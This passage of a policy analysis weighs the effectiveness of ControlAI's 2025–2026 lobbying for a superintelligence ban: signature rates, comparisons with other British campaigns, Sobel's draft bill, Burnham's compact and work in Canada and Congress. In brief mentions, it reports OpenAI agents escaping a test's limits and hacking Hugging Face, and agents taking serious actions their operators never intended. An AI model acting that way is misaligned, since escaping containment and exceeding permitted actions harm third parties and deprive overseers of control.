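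García Martínez could still be right that each signature took less work. The conversion rate rose, although ControlAI was also improving its briefings and AI was becoming more alarming. The signatures gathered outside meetings are better evidence. If 48.5% of roughly 160 meetings produced a signature, meetings account for about 78 signatories, and around 45 others must have signed by email or before their meeting began. Some of them plausibly signed because a colleague recommended it. But signatures obtained without a briefing also weaken the case for briefings.

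The total is also a poor guide to votes in Parliament. Thirty-two of the 125 belong to the devolved legislatures, which cannot pass the law the statement calls for. The other 93 are split almost equally between the two houses at Westminster, so only about 47 are MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons.

Growth seems to have slowed further since May. Ahmed reported "more than 125" lawmakers on 30 July. In an undated comment, Miotti mentioned more than 130, though he may have been including lawmakers outside Britain. ControlAI may be running out of easy recruits, or its staff may have moved on to the bill and to other countries.

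### Eight other campaigns

A raw total is hard to judge, so in May 2026 lgonza, an Effective Altruism Forum user, and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They concluded that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer and are still members. ControlAI also supplied some of the data and had the chance to comment on a draft. The co-authors disclose all of this.

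They calculate that ControlAI recruited about 31 parliamentarians for each year of work by a member of its parliamentary staff. They say this beats Zero Hour, a climate group that they consider the closest match, but their text gives no equivalent figure for it. Their data allow the same calculation for most of the campaigns:

| Campaign | Lawmakers recruited | Duration | Parliamentary staff | Lawmakers per staff-year |
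|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | about 3 | about 31 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 1 to 2 | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 1 year | 3 to 5 | 17 to 29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 3 years | 0.5 to 2, informal | 8 to 33 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 | 6 to 12 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3 to 5 | 2 to 3 |
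| Results UK | 375 | 40 years | 6 to 8 | 1 to 2 |

The other two campaigns recruited voters and local councillors, so they are not comparable.

ControlAI does well on this measure, but it isn't exceptional. Its number of signatories per staff-year falls in the middle of Zero Hour's range, so which group ranks higher depends on whether Zero Hour had one parliamentary worker or two. With one and a half, the two groups would be almost equal. ControlAI's figure also depends on the starting date. García Martínez writes that the briefings and requests for signatures began in September 2024. Counting from then gives 20 months and lowers the figure to 25.

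The result looks worse for ControlAI if only MPs are counted. It recruited about 47, or roughly 12 per staff-year. Zero Hour recruited 192 MPs, or 17 to 35 per staff-year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, recruited only MPs. Both groups therefore did better than ControlAI in the House of Commons, which matters most for passing laws.

These figures probably overstate Zero Hour's efficiency, because they leave out a large amount of unpaid lobbying. Zero Hour had more than 75,000 registered supporters, and most of its roughly 15 workers were volunteers. Based on total staff instead, Zero Hour recruited about 3 parliamentarians per worker per year and ControlAI recruited 6 to 10, even though some of ControlAI's employees worked on other countries. The People's Pledge recruited more than either, at 15 to 22.

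ControlAI's subject was also much newer. When Zero Hour began in 2020, Parliament had already passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge began with 61% of the public in favour of a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Before ControlAI's campaign, lgonza and the co-author could find only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, the American congressman Ted Lieu. Given this, matching established causes is impressive. The eight campaigns used for comparison were also fairly successful, so an average campaign would probably have done worse.

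Miotti and colleagues list six advantages that a campaign might have at launch, such as celebrity supporters or founders inside Parliament, and say that ControlAI had none of them. But ControlAI had other advantages that the list leaves out. It got a great deal of free news coverage, and it could cite the 2023 extinction statement, which Miotti and colleagues say "greatly helped" them. Heads of AI companies had signed the statement, so ControlAI could quote leaders of the industry it wanted to restrict, which few new campaigns can do.

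The length of each campaign also affects the comparison. A new group approaches the most sympathetic politicians first, so its early rate is usually its best. Comparing the first 16 months of both campaigns would be fairer, but the published figures for Zero Hour only give its average over five and a half years.

ControlAI recruited parliamentarians about as efficiently as a good campaign on a familiar subject, which does not support the claim that it was exceptionally efficient. The result is still strong, because ControlAI's subject sounded outlandish to many of the people it met.

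### Who agrees to a meeting

ControlAI's conversion rate of nearly half comes from lawmakers who agreed to meet, and they were probably more worried or curious than their colleagues. Andrea Miotti (2026) writes that the group began with cold outreach to all British lawmakers, about 1,700 including those in the devolved legislatures. By May 2026 it had held just over 160 meetings, so only about one in ten had agreed to meet. ControlAI therefore can't expect half of the remaining 1,500 or so to sign if it eventually meets them.

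Some of those who signed after a briefing would probably have signed without one, as about 45 people did. But García Martínez reports that many parliamentarians knew almost nothing about the subject beforehand, and they seem unlikely to have endorsed this particular statement if nobody had asked them to. ControlAI surely deserves credit for most of the signatures, though it is much less clear how many parliamentarians changed their minds because of the briefings.

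Lgonza and a co-author argue that ControlAI must have been the main reason so many British parliamentarians spoke out about extinction, because lawmakers in no other country had done so in such numbers. The argument is reasonable, since lawmakers in France or Italy saw much of the same AI news. But Britain had also hosted the first AI Safety Summit and is home to Google DeepMind, so its politicians had more reason than most to think about the subject. ControlAI could have gathered better evidence of its influence, with almost no extra effort, by contacting lawmakers in a random order.

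About half of the parliamentarians briefed did not sign, although the statement was mild and practised briefers had explained the argument to them, usually in person. Some may have disagreed, and others may never sign campaign statements, but in any case ignorance was not the only thing holding them back. The briefings support ControlAI's theory for about half of a sympathetic group, and only for a very small commitment.

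A commenter on the group's funding plan suggested that politicians might be good at "saying reassuring things" without letting them affect what they do. Another asked how ControlAI avoids chasing signatures for their own sake. ControlAI replied that it had already moved on to harder goals, such as the public declarations. These are a better measure than signatures because a speech takes more effort and colleagues can challenge it, though it is still only a public position.

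### Ten thousand emails

ControlAI also has an online tool that helps people write to their representatives, so briefings and constituent pressure can be compared within one campaign. Over 200,000 people are on its mailing list, about a quarter of them in Britain. British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, and ControlAI estimates that the emails alone produced 5 to 10 signatories.

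That works out at one signatory for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with one for about every two briefings, but a briefing takes much longer than an email. If each email took three minutes, supporters spent 50 to 100 hours on each signatory. ControlAI's three parliamentary staff worked for about four staff-years in total, or a little over 50 hours for each of the 125 signatories. The figure rises to about 85 hours if they get credit only for the 78 or so who signed after a meeting. The two methods may therefore take similar amounts of human effort. ControlAI has to pay its staff but not its supporters, though it does have to pay for the tool and for recruiting people to use it.

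So few emails are also a weak test of voters' influence. If all 10,000 had gone to MPs, each MP would have received about 15 over many months, which would not worry anyone with a majority of several thousand.

The estimate also leaves out any effect the emails had on the briefings. An MP who has heard from a dozen constituents may be more willing to meet ControlAI, and the group would then credit the resulting signature to the briefing. García Martínez thinks the emails helped in this way, by making the problem more prominent just as MPs saw their colleagues getting involved.

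Members of the House of Lords offer another small piece of evidence. They have no constituents and never face an election, yet about as many peers as MPs have signed, even though García Martínez gave fewer first briefings to peers (about 49) than to MPs (about 59). This shows that politicians can sign without pressure from voters. But PauseAI's leaders could reply that peers find it easier to speak out because they can't be voted out, and that MPs need the added pressure.

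### A budget of $50 million

No good public figure exists for the cost of the British campaign. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI puts ControlAI's whole budget at about ten times that of his own organisation, which would make it roughly $2 million a year. This is a rival's estimate, but it is plausible for a staff of 9 to 15. In the lobby register of the German Bundestag (2026), ControlAI's American arm, which is only part of the organisation, declared donations of between €110,001 and €120,000 for February to December 2025, nearly all from Secure Future Research.

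A donor who commented on *Stop donating to AI safety research* named ControlAI as their favourite lobbying group because it writes so much about its work. The donor said lobbying is usually too opaque for outsiders to tell who is good at it. They could not easily support ControlAI, though, because it only accepts gifts of $100,000 or more.

Miotti and colleagues want $50 million a year to triple the work in Britain, match the current British effort in every other G7 country and the EU's institutions, and buy about $16 million of advertising. They estimate that this would have around a 10% chance of leading to an international ban, or 30% with $500 million a year. The post attributes these estimates "mostly" to gut feeling, and several readers objected to using them to ask for money. One co-author explained that two members of the team had guessed separately and arrived at similar figures.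 The team then changed the post's title, which had promised a 10% chance.

The British results do little to support the estimate. One condition that Miotti and colleagues list is that extinction from AI becomes a top-ten political issue in the United States and two or three other major countries. Persuading 47 MPs to sign a statement is a very different task. ControlAI has shown that a small staff can get meetings and signatures, and it could probably repeat that elsewhere, but nobody yet knows how to get from meetings and signatures to an issue that decides elections.

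### The people who weren't in the room

ControlAI has mostly spoken to backbenchers, peers and former ministers, while AI companies have been talking to the government. In official records, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from October 2024 to December 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, the industry had 314 meetings, about five a week and nearly nine times as many as everyone else. Google and DeepMind alone had 37, more than all the non-industry groups combined.

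Few of the 530 meetings can have been about whether to halt AI development, since a minister who meets Google may be discussing a new data centre or training for teachers. The records also leave out ControlAI's meetings with ordinary MPs, because MPs do not have to disclose them. But by ControlAI's own account, the executive would have to negotiate a treaty, and the group has been most successful with people who can only ask ministers to do so.

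Lobbying has not yet persuaded the government to introduce binding rules. When the number of signatories passed 100 in December 2025, the government replied that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office and given it a complete draft bill. It has also invited any MP willing to introduce the bill to get in touch.

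## The British bill to ban superintelligence

Signing ControlAI's statement commits a politician to very little, so what British lawmakers did afterwards matters more. Between December 2025 and November 2026 they held debates in both houses, proposed emergency powers over data centres and introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The government refused to support the bill on the day it appeared. By the end of November, though, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was calling for an international agreement to keep AI under human control, and campaigners could claim that he had moved partway towards their position.

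### The first debates

Iqbal Mohamed MP secured the Westminster Hall debate of 10 December 2025, which PauseAI UK says it proposed. In the official record, republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), one MP complained about chatbots that tell people with eating disorders how to lose more weight, and Mohamed agreed that such chatbots needed regulation. That worry is reasonable, but a government can address it without restricting the training of new models.

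The House of Lords addressed the campaigners' subject more directly. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a short debate in Grand Committee, where peers discuss business without voting. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), he called the arrival of superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked ministers about a moratorium. This was an oral question, which usually gets about ten minutes, rather than a full debate. The reply, apparently from the minister, was that people still disagreed about what superintelligence means and whether anyone can achieve it. According to Westminster Brief, which also republishes parliamentary records, the minister added that the AI Security Institute was helping the government assess emerging risks.

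ControlAI takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords and may well have suggested them. But Fairfax built his question around a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, that autonomous AI systems might one day evade human control. That warning gave him good reason to question ministers even if no campaigner had contacted him.

### The shutdown amendment

In March 2026 Alex Sobel proposed new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let a minister order data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the clause as joint work with Sobel and reports that more than ten MPs from several parties support it. Sobel had argued for regulation the previous December in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*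 (Sobel, 2025).

Amending a government bill is a sensible tactic, because ministers will find parliamentary time for the bill. NC12 would also have put a definition of superintelligence into British law, perhaps the first in any country's law. But it would not have stopped anyone from training a more powerful model, since it dealt only with what to do once something had gone wrong.

NC12 does not seem to have passed. A UK Parliament timetable, apparently for the same bill, shows the bill completing its Commons stages on 16 June, but ControlAI, which would have had good reason to announce a success, describes the clause only as a proposal. It is unclear whether MPs voted on NC12 or Sobel withdrew it.

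### What the bill would prohibit

Sobel's next attempt, a bill he introduced in September, was far more ambitious. It was based on ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which has 42 clauses. Under the draft, a system counts as superintelligent if it could seriously damage Britain's security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

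Most campaigners define superintelligence by comparing it with human ability. The bill's definition depends only on whether the state could still do its job, which suits a bill about national security and avoids arguments about what intelligence is. But nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army. The definition may also cover more than the bill's title suggests, since a system that excelled only at hacking could perhaps meet it.

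Intentionally or recklessly developing such a system would be a crime punishable by up to life in prison. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would normally have to order the destruction of the model and the code and hardware behind it. Having expected benefits or followed a voluntary safety code would not be a defence.

A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late, so the draft also restricts the steps towards it. It names four abilities as warning signs when a system can use them without meaningful human direction:

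- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into harmful acts
- acquiring money
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

Developers would have to filter their training data and adjust their training methods to keep models from getting materially better at any of these. Deliberately automating AI research would carry the same penalties as building superintelligence.

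These restrictions would affect AI companies much sooner than the ban in the bill's title. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs on 7 September that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He added that the newest models were well ahead of that trend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). At this rate, nearly every new frontier model would be materially better at breaking into computers than the last one. The draft would then presume that the developer of each such model had run a substantial risk of helping to create superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had ignored the risk or acted unreasonably, but few companies would want to rely on prosecutors failing to do so. In practice, the ban would be close to a pause on frontier training, as would the treaty that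 Scher and colleagues drafted.

The Home Secretary would enforce the bill. Inspectors could test a company's AI without letting the company watch, and suppliers of AI computing would have to keep a register of their customers. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop specific work for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule. This would go further than NC12, which dealt with data centres.

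The ban would apply only to activities in Britain, but it would cover a project if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happened there. Google DeepMind therefore could not avoid it just by designing a model in London and training it in an American data centre. Work done wholly abroad would remain legal, so the bill could not stop OpenAI or a Chinese company from building superintelligence in its own country.

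The draft bill would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban with inspections. Ministers would have to convene at least one international meeting in each half of the year and report annually on their progress. A court cannot make other countries agree, so the duty would only ensure that Britain kept trying.

The draft also contains errors. For example, the clause on fines for neglecting the required precautions cites the wrong subsection, which instead requires the Home Secretary to review those precautions. A government that supported the policy would certainly rewrite the text before passing it.

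### Ten minutes in the Commons

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP up to ten minutes to argue for a new law. An opponent may speak for the same length of time, and MPs then decide whether to allow the bill to be introduced. They usually agree without a vote, because doing so commits nobody to supporting it.

Sobel presented the ban as a matter of sovereignty. In the speech, which Pinsent Masons quote, he compared superintelligence to a rogue power stationed inside Britain's data centres and said the country needed to "take back control", the slogan of the Brexit campaign. He also praised AI's benefits for science and medicine. An MP could agree with the speech, or with ControlAI's statement, and still be enthusiastic about AI in general.

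After its introduction, a bill needs a second reading, when MPs first debate and vote on its principle. Only a few Fridays each session are set aside for backbenchers' bills, and Ten Minute Rule bills normally come after the bills of MPs who won a ballot for time. If MPs do not reach a bill on its scheduled Friday, it can advance only if nobody objects, and a single MP calling out "Object" delays it to another date.

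MPs used this method on one bill after another on a single day in 2025, according to a record on Westminster Brief. One was the Climate and Nature Bill. Zero Hour, which campaigns mainly for that bill, has far more MPs behind it than ControlAI does, but an objection was still enough to hold the bill up. Support from a minority of MPs therefore does little for a backbench bill unless the government also wants it, or at least decides not to obstruct it.

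The second reading of Sobel's bill was due on 13 November. It is unclear whether MPs reached the bill or somebody objected to it, but it almost certainly did not advance. Approval would have been a surprising defeat for the government, and on 2 December Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) still described dedicated AI legislation as something for later.

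The bill's supporters almost certainly expected this outcome. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted that MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness. The bill served that purpose fairly well because it gave ControlAI a specific proposal to ask the prime minister to support.

### The letter and the warnings from inside the companies

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to do so and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to pursue an international agreement in 2027. According to Stan, the signatories included 15 former ministers, the former head of the civil service Robin Butler, and politicians as far apart as John McDonnell on the Labour left and the Conservative Zac Goldsmith. ControlAI published the letter.

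The letter arrived just after warnings about extinction from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger had made headlines. Many more people were now talking about the danger that ControlAI had been describing to lawmakers for two years.

These warnings did not cause the bill. ControlAI had published its draft by 7 September, and Coxon's post about the resignation appears to date from the night after Sobel's speech. A 42-clause bill also takes time to write, and Sobel had been working on the subject for at least nine months. It is less clear whether the warnings affected the letter. ControlAI may have begun collecting names before the resignation, from supporters it had already recruited, or the news may have made it unusually easy to find 70 people in three days. A list of who had signed by 8 September would show which explanation is right.

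There is no sign that PauseAI UK or letters from constituents played a part in the bill. PauseAI demonstrated outside Downing Street a week after the bill was introduced. The voters who signed up to PauseAI that month may have strengthened the supporters' case later, but the bill and the letter already existed by then.

The behaviour of AI systems had alarmed ministers before the staff warnings did. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary promises by AI companies were still sufficient, and requested an answer by 18 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan's statement of 7 September also covered incidents, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, in which agents had taken serious actions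 their operators never intended.

He made that statement the day before Sobel's speech, so he may have wanted to show that the government was acting before MPs heard the case for a ban. But the incidents alone were reason enough to make it.

### The government says no

For most of 2026 ministers argued that Britain should regulate particular uses of AI. In May one of them answered a question about existential risk by pointing to rules that apply at the point of use and to new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief. The government repeated this position in the Lords in July, when its spokesperson said that ministers would legislate where they needed to but thought the best rules were specific to each context, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. This approach can deal with a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but it does not stop a company from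 training a more capable model, because that model is not yet in use.

On 8 September the government said that it would not back Sobel's ban but was "exploring" narrower action against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). This was before the uproar over Coxon. In a letter to another committee chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September, Narayan (2026) went no further than keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

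At Labour's party conference, Narayan said that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put his claim to lawyers, who were unconvinced. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was overstating the position. A developer that trains on copyrighted work without permission may have to pay the owners, but it is unlikely to be committing a crime.

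The argument is also hard to reconcile with Narayan's own statement to Parliament a few weeks earlier that he wanted Britain to be a country that develops the most advanced AI. If Britain cannot build superintelligence, it would lose almost nothing by banning it, and the government could adopt a ban just to strengthen its position in negotiations. If Britain might one day be able to build it, copyright is a poor safeguard, because a developer can buy licences.

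A second group of lawmakers was pressing for a British AI law for different reasons. On 14 September the joint committee on human rights, which includes MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill. The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) presented this as a response to panic about extinction. That seems unlikely, because a committee cannot investigate, agree and publish a report within a week of the panic. The committee's 20 recommendations included legal duties for AI developers and a ban on using AI to infer people's emotions. Ministers had two months to reply (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, 2026). They could accept every recommendation Rijo described without restricting frontier training.

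### Ben Lake's debate

Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, took the demand for binding rules to the main Commons chamber on 19 November. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had given the date as the evening of 26 October, but the House of Commons' *Order Paper for Monday 26 October 2026* (2026) does not list the debate among that day's chamber business. The November date comes from *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026), published on the morning of the debate. Lake described the debate as the first on the subject in the chamber, which is consistent with Mohamed's debate a year earlier because that was held in Westminster Hall, a separate room.

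Lake planned to ask the government to restrict "runaway machine intelligence", regulate the most powerful systems and use the G20 presidency to seek international rules. ControlAI wanted something similar and may have helped him, though its role in this debate is much less clear than its role in Sobel's bill. In his own explanation before the debate, Lake cited outside events, including AI systems that had hacked companies and breached government systems, and the engineer who had recently left Anthropic. The staff warnings came too late to have prompted the bill, but they plainly helped Lake make his case.

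It is unclear how the minister replied. Backbench debates cannot force a government to legislate, so the reply would have mattered mainly if the minister had announced a change of policy. The prime minister set out the government's position eleven days later.

### Burnham's compact

Burnham had promised at the party conference to put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and then develop a global code. On 30 November he gave a speech that the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of it. He said Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency and that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The same day, Burnham sent his *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) to that committee,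 which consists mostly of the MPs who chair the other Commons committees.

His diagnosis was close to ControlAI's, but his remedy differed on nearly every point that matters for an AI halt.

| | Sobel's bill and the September letter | Burnham's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Nobody builds superintelligence | Humans always keep control of AI |
| Limits on development | Criminal penalties for building superintelligence or automating AI research | No stated limit |
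| International agreement | A worldwide ban with inspections | A compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use |
| British law | A ban three months after the bill passes | International principles first, a dedicated bill later |

ControlAI thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence, so keeping humans in control means not building one. But a company that believes it can control its systems could sign up to Burnham's principle and carry on training them. Governments might eventually use independent checks to decide when to stop a project, but only if somebody had the power to act on the results.

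Sobel wanted Britain to ban superintelligence at home while seeking a treaty, partly so that it could lead by example. If Britain waited for other countries first, any of them could delay its ban. The G20 includes the United States and China and normally works by consensus, so its members may take a long time to agree on anything more than broad principles.

### Did the campaign move the government?

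Campaigners can plausibly argue that their two years of briefings succeeded by creating a group of politicians who were ready to make a specific request when the public became frightened. In January a minister would not accept that superintelligence was achievable. In September more than 70 lawmakers asked the prime minister to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and within weeks he had promised to put AI at the centre of the presidency. By November he was warning about self-improving AI in terms similar to ControlAI's.

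But the government also had good reason to adopt milder language if it wanted to avoid a ban. Rejecting the bill without offering an alternative would have looked careless after a summer of AI incidents. An international compact let Burnham agree with the campaigners about the danger, put off a British law and avoid a fight with an industry whose investment he wanted. Narayan's claim that superintelligence was already effectively banned fits this reading well, since Narayan accepted the campaign's goal while making its bill sound unnecessary.

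The two readings are compatible, because a government under no pressure would not need a milder alternative. It is harder to tell who applied that pressure. Before Sobel introduced his bill, the summer's incidents had already prompted questions from Onwurah and a ministerial statement. The staff warnings then made the danger front-page news. Burnham, a new prime minister, had given his AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table, which Sobel saw as an opening. Any British leader preparing to chair the G20 in 2027 would probably have put AI on the agenda.

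ControlAI therefore deserves most of the credit for the bill and much of it for the letter, but probably only a small share for the compact. It drafted the bill and published the letter, but nobody in government has said that either document shaped Burnham's speech. The milder-language reading also better explains what the government did, because it still refused a ban on 30 November, as it had on 8 September, even though the public had become far more alarmed. If Britain's draft of the compact names a kind of AI that companies may not build, that judgement will need revising.

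## Lobbying and protest in the United States and Canada

Andrea Miotti calls Britain ControlAI's "proof of concept", and the group has since taken the same approach to Canada, Germany and the United States. It got meetings faster in Canada than in Britain, and some Canadian lawmakers have asked for a treaty to prohibit superintelligence. Progress is harder to see in Washington. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a stronger halt than most campaigners expected from Congress, but there is little evidence that lobbyists or protesters persuaded them.

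### One lobbyist in Ottawa

Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who used to work with Yoshua Bengio at Mila, an institute in Quebec, leads ControlAI's Canadian work. ControlAI reports that it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators, over a quarter of Parliament, in just over nine months. Buteau alone briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026. ControlAI still had only one staff member in Canada that March, so he probably held most of the meetings. If he held nearly all of them, he briefed lawmakers at a rate of about 160 a year, roughly four times the British team's rate per person.

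Buteau had some advantages. He could show Canadian lawmakers a long list of British supporters, whereas ControlAI's British staff had started with none. He was also a scientist talking about his own field, in a country where two of the best-known people warning about AI, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, live and work. Germany, where ControlAI also had one staff member, may be a harder test, but Miotti gives only a combined figure for the two countries. The number of lawmakers briefed in Canada and Germany rose from about 50 to more than 100 in two months.

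ControlAI's staff have testified to four Canadian parliamentary committees, those on human rights and communications in the Senate and those on privacy and industry in the House of Commons. Connor Leahy, the group's US director, told a House committee that Canada should publicly recognise superintelligence as a threat and start negotiating a treaty against it. The House of Commons record shows that he also asked Canada to prevent anyone from developing it on Canadian soil. On 15 April 2026 he warned a Senate committee that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

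Miotti claims that ControlAI's work "led to a series of hearings" on AI risk and superintelligence. This probably overstates its role in some of them. The industry committee was studying what AI would do for Canadian businesses, and Giuliani (2026), a volunteer with the disarmament group Mines Action Canada, describes sessions on defence, autonomous weapons and public trust. A country with a minister for AI would have held hearings like these anyway. But ControlAI may well have influenced who testified. Besides Miotti, Buteau and Leahy, the witnesses included people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, as well as David Krueger of Evitable. Committee members could easily confirm who suggested these names. The industry committee finished its hearings on 16 June and planned to report in the autumn. A recommendation on superintelligence in that report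 would be much better evidence of influence than invitations to testify.

### The Canadian statement

In June 2026 ControlAI's Canadian campaign statement had support from several parties. Like Alex Sobel's British amendment, it defines superintelligent AI as systems that can evade human control, endanger a country's security on their own and destabilise international relations. It calls on Canada to negotiate an international agreement, with verification, to prohibit the development of such systems.

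The Canadian statement goes well beyond the one that 125 British parliamentarians signed, which asked only for binding regulation. Its signatories have clearly endorsed an international ban, but it does not explicitly ask for a ban within Canada, the most immediate of Leahy's three requests.

ControlAI listed 13 supporters by name in early June. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists 16 later that month, after three more senators had joined. Nine of the 16 are MPs:

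- **Liberals:** Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, all former cabinet ministers
- **Conservatives:** William Stevenson, Joël Godin, Cathay Wagantall and Arnold Viersen
- **Bloc Québécois:** Martin Champoux, on behalf of all the party's MPs
- **Independent:** Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay

The other seven are the senators Colin Deacon, Tony Loffreda, Kim Pate, Paulette Senior, Judy White, Jim Quinn and Mary Jane McCallum.

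Champoux's signature makes the total hard to interpret because it could count as one supporter or as every Bloc MP. The second count gives about 36 supporters, or 8% of Parliament, while counting only the 16 named Canadians gives less than 4%. In Britain, just over 70 members of the two houses, or about 5%, signed the September letter backing Sobel's ban. A party's endorsement may be worth more than 20 individual ones because its MPs can ask questions and move motions together, but it is much weaker evidence than individual signatures that a briefing persuaded each MP.

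The 16 named supporters are about one in eight of the lawmakers ControlAI had briefed, whereas nearly half of those it briefed in Britain later signed. The difference may shrink as more Canadians sign, but one would expect a smaller share of lawmakers to sign a more demanding statement. ControlAI can apparently get meetings in a new country quickly, and it can get some politicians to endorse a ban, but it can't assume that as large a share will sign a stronger statement as signed the British one.

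The Canadian government has not adopted the demand. The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026), published after Jacob Coxon's warning, reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing". Asked whether AI posed an existential risk, he replied, "We take all the risks seriously." He pointed to $50 million for Canada's AI Safety Institute and announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, which is trying to build a safer kind of AI. The following week, Canada and 19 other countries called at the United Nations for stronger oversight of AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

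Research and oversight could both be useful, but neither requires any company to stop. Like the British government, Solomon accepted that the problem was serious and offered something other than a ban. His greater openness to regulation is also hard to credit to ControlAI, because he was speaking about a week after Coxon's resignation, when nearly every government had to say something.

There was little visible public pressure in Canada for a halt to AI development. A photograph in *'State of emergency'* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) shows people marching in Vancouver in June 2026, but they were protesting against new AI data centres. In the same article, Krueger argued that even slowing AI development would not be enough.

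### Ninety offices and eighteen members

ControlAI's American campaign began in mid-2025. By spring 2026, it had briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices, with about one staff member for most of the previous five months. In Washington, ControlAI met mostly congressional staff, whereas in Britain parliamentarians attended nine out of ten first briefings in person.

Lobbyists meet with aides partly because a member of the House represents around 760,000 people and relies on aides to study most subjects. These meetings are still useful, since an aide can draft a bill or advise the member how to vote. But the aide then has to persuade the member, who may hear a shorter and less alarming version of the argument.

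ControlAI now reports having spoken with over 100 members of Congress and staff combined. That is no higher than the sum of the spring figures, so it is unclear how much the campaign has grown since then. The 18 members are about 3% of Congress. The figures measure contact, since they count conversations rather than signatures.

Many members still have other worries about AI. At a gathering of House members in spring 2026, some fears of destruction came up, but one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. Others asked about fake pornography, military systems that might refuse to attack, and data centres' energy use. ControlAI's diagnosis seems partly right here. Members were paying attention to AI, but anyone who wanted them to consider a ban would have had to compete with several other subjects.

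ControlAI also puts some constituent pressure on Congress. Miotti reports that more than 30,000 people had used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers by early 2026. British supporters had sent a little over 10,000 emails by May, so roughly 150,000 of the messages must have gone to American lawmakers. If they all went to Congress, each member received about 280, compared with about 15 per British MP, though the average American district has several times as many voters. Each person sent about five messages on average, so far fewer constituents took part than the message count suggests.

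### PauseAI US sends the voters

PauseAI US sends volunteers to brief and lobby their own members of Congress. This was part of the plan for its April 2026 trip to Washington, but it is unclear how many offices the volunteers reached.

A constituent usually has less expertise than someone like Leahy, but can vote for or against the member being briefed, which he can almost never do. A volunteer can also return every few months and check whether the member has done anything. On PauseAI's theory, voting power and repeat visits should matter more than a slightly better explanation of the danger. But if ControlAI is right that most lawmakers simply do not know about the problem, a nervous volunteer might waste the only meeting an office will give.

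Good materials can reduce this disadvantage. *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, by Alon Torres, contains a four-page document to leave with congressional offices and a one-page sheet for the speaker to use during the meeting. The four-page document covers expert warnings, the speed of AI progress, incidents of models misbehaving, and possible policies based on existing national security powers. It also includes polling, which gives aides a political reason to act.

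The easiest way to compare the two groups would be for both to record which offices they visited and whether the member later made a statement or sponsored a bill. They could then compare offices visited only by a ControlAI briefer with offices visited only by constituents. They would need to allow for the fact that PauseAI US can send constituents only where it has volunteers, probably in more liberal and better educated districts.

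### The Sanders–Casar bill

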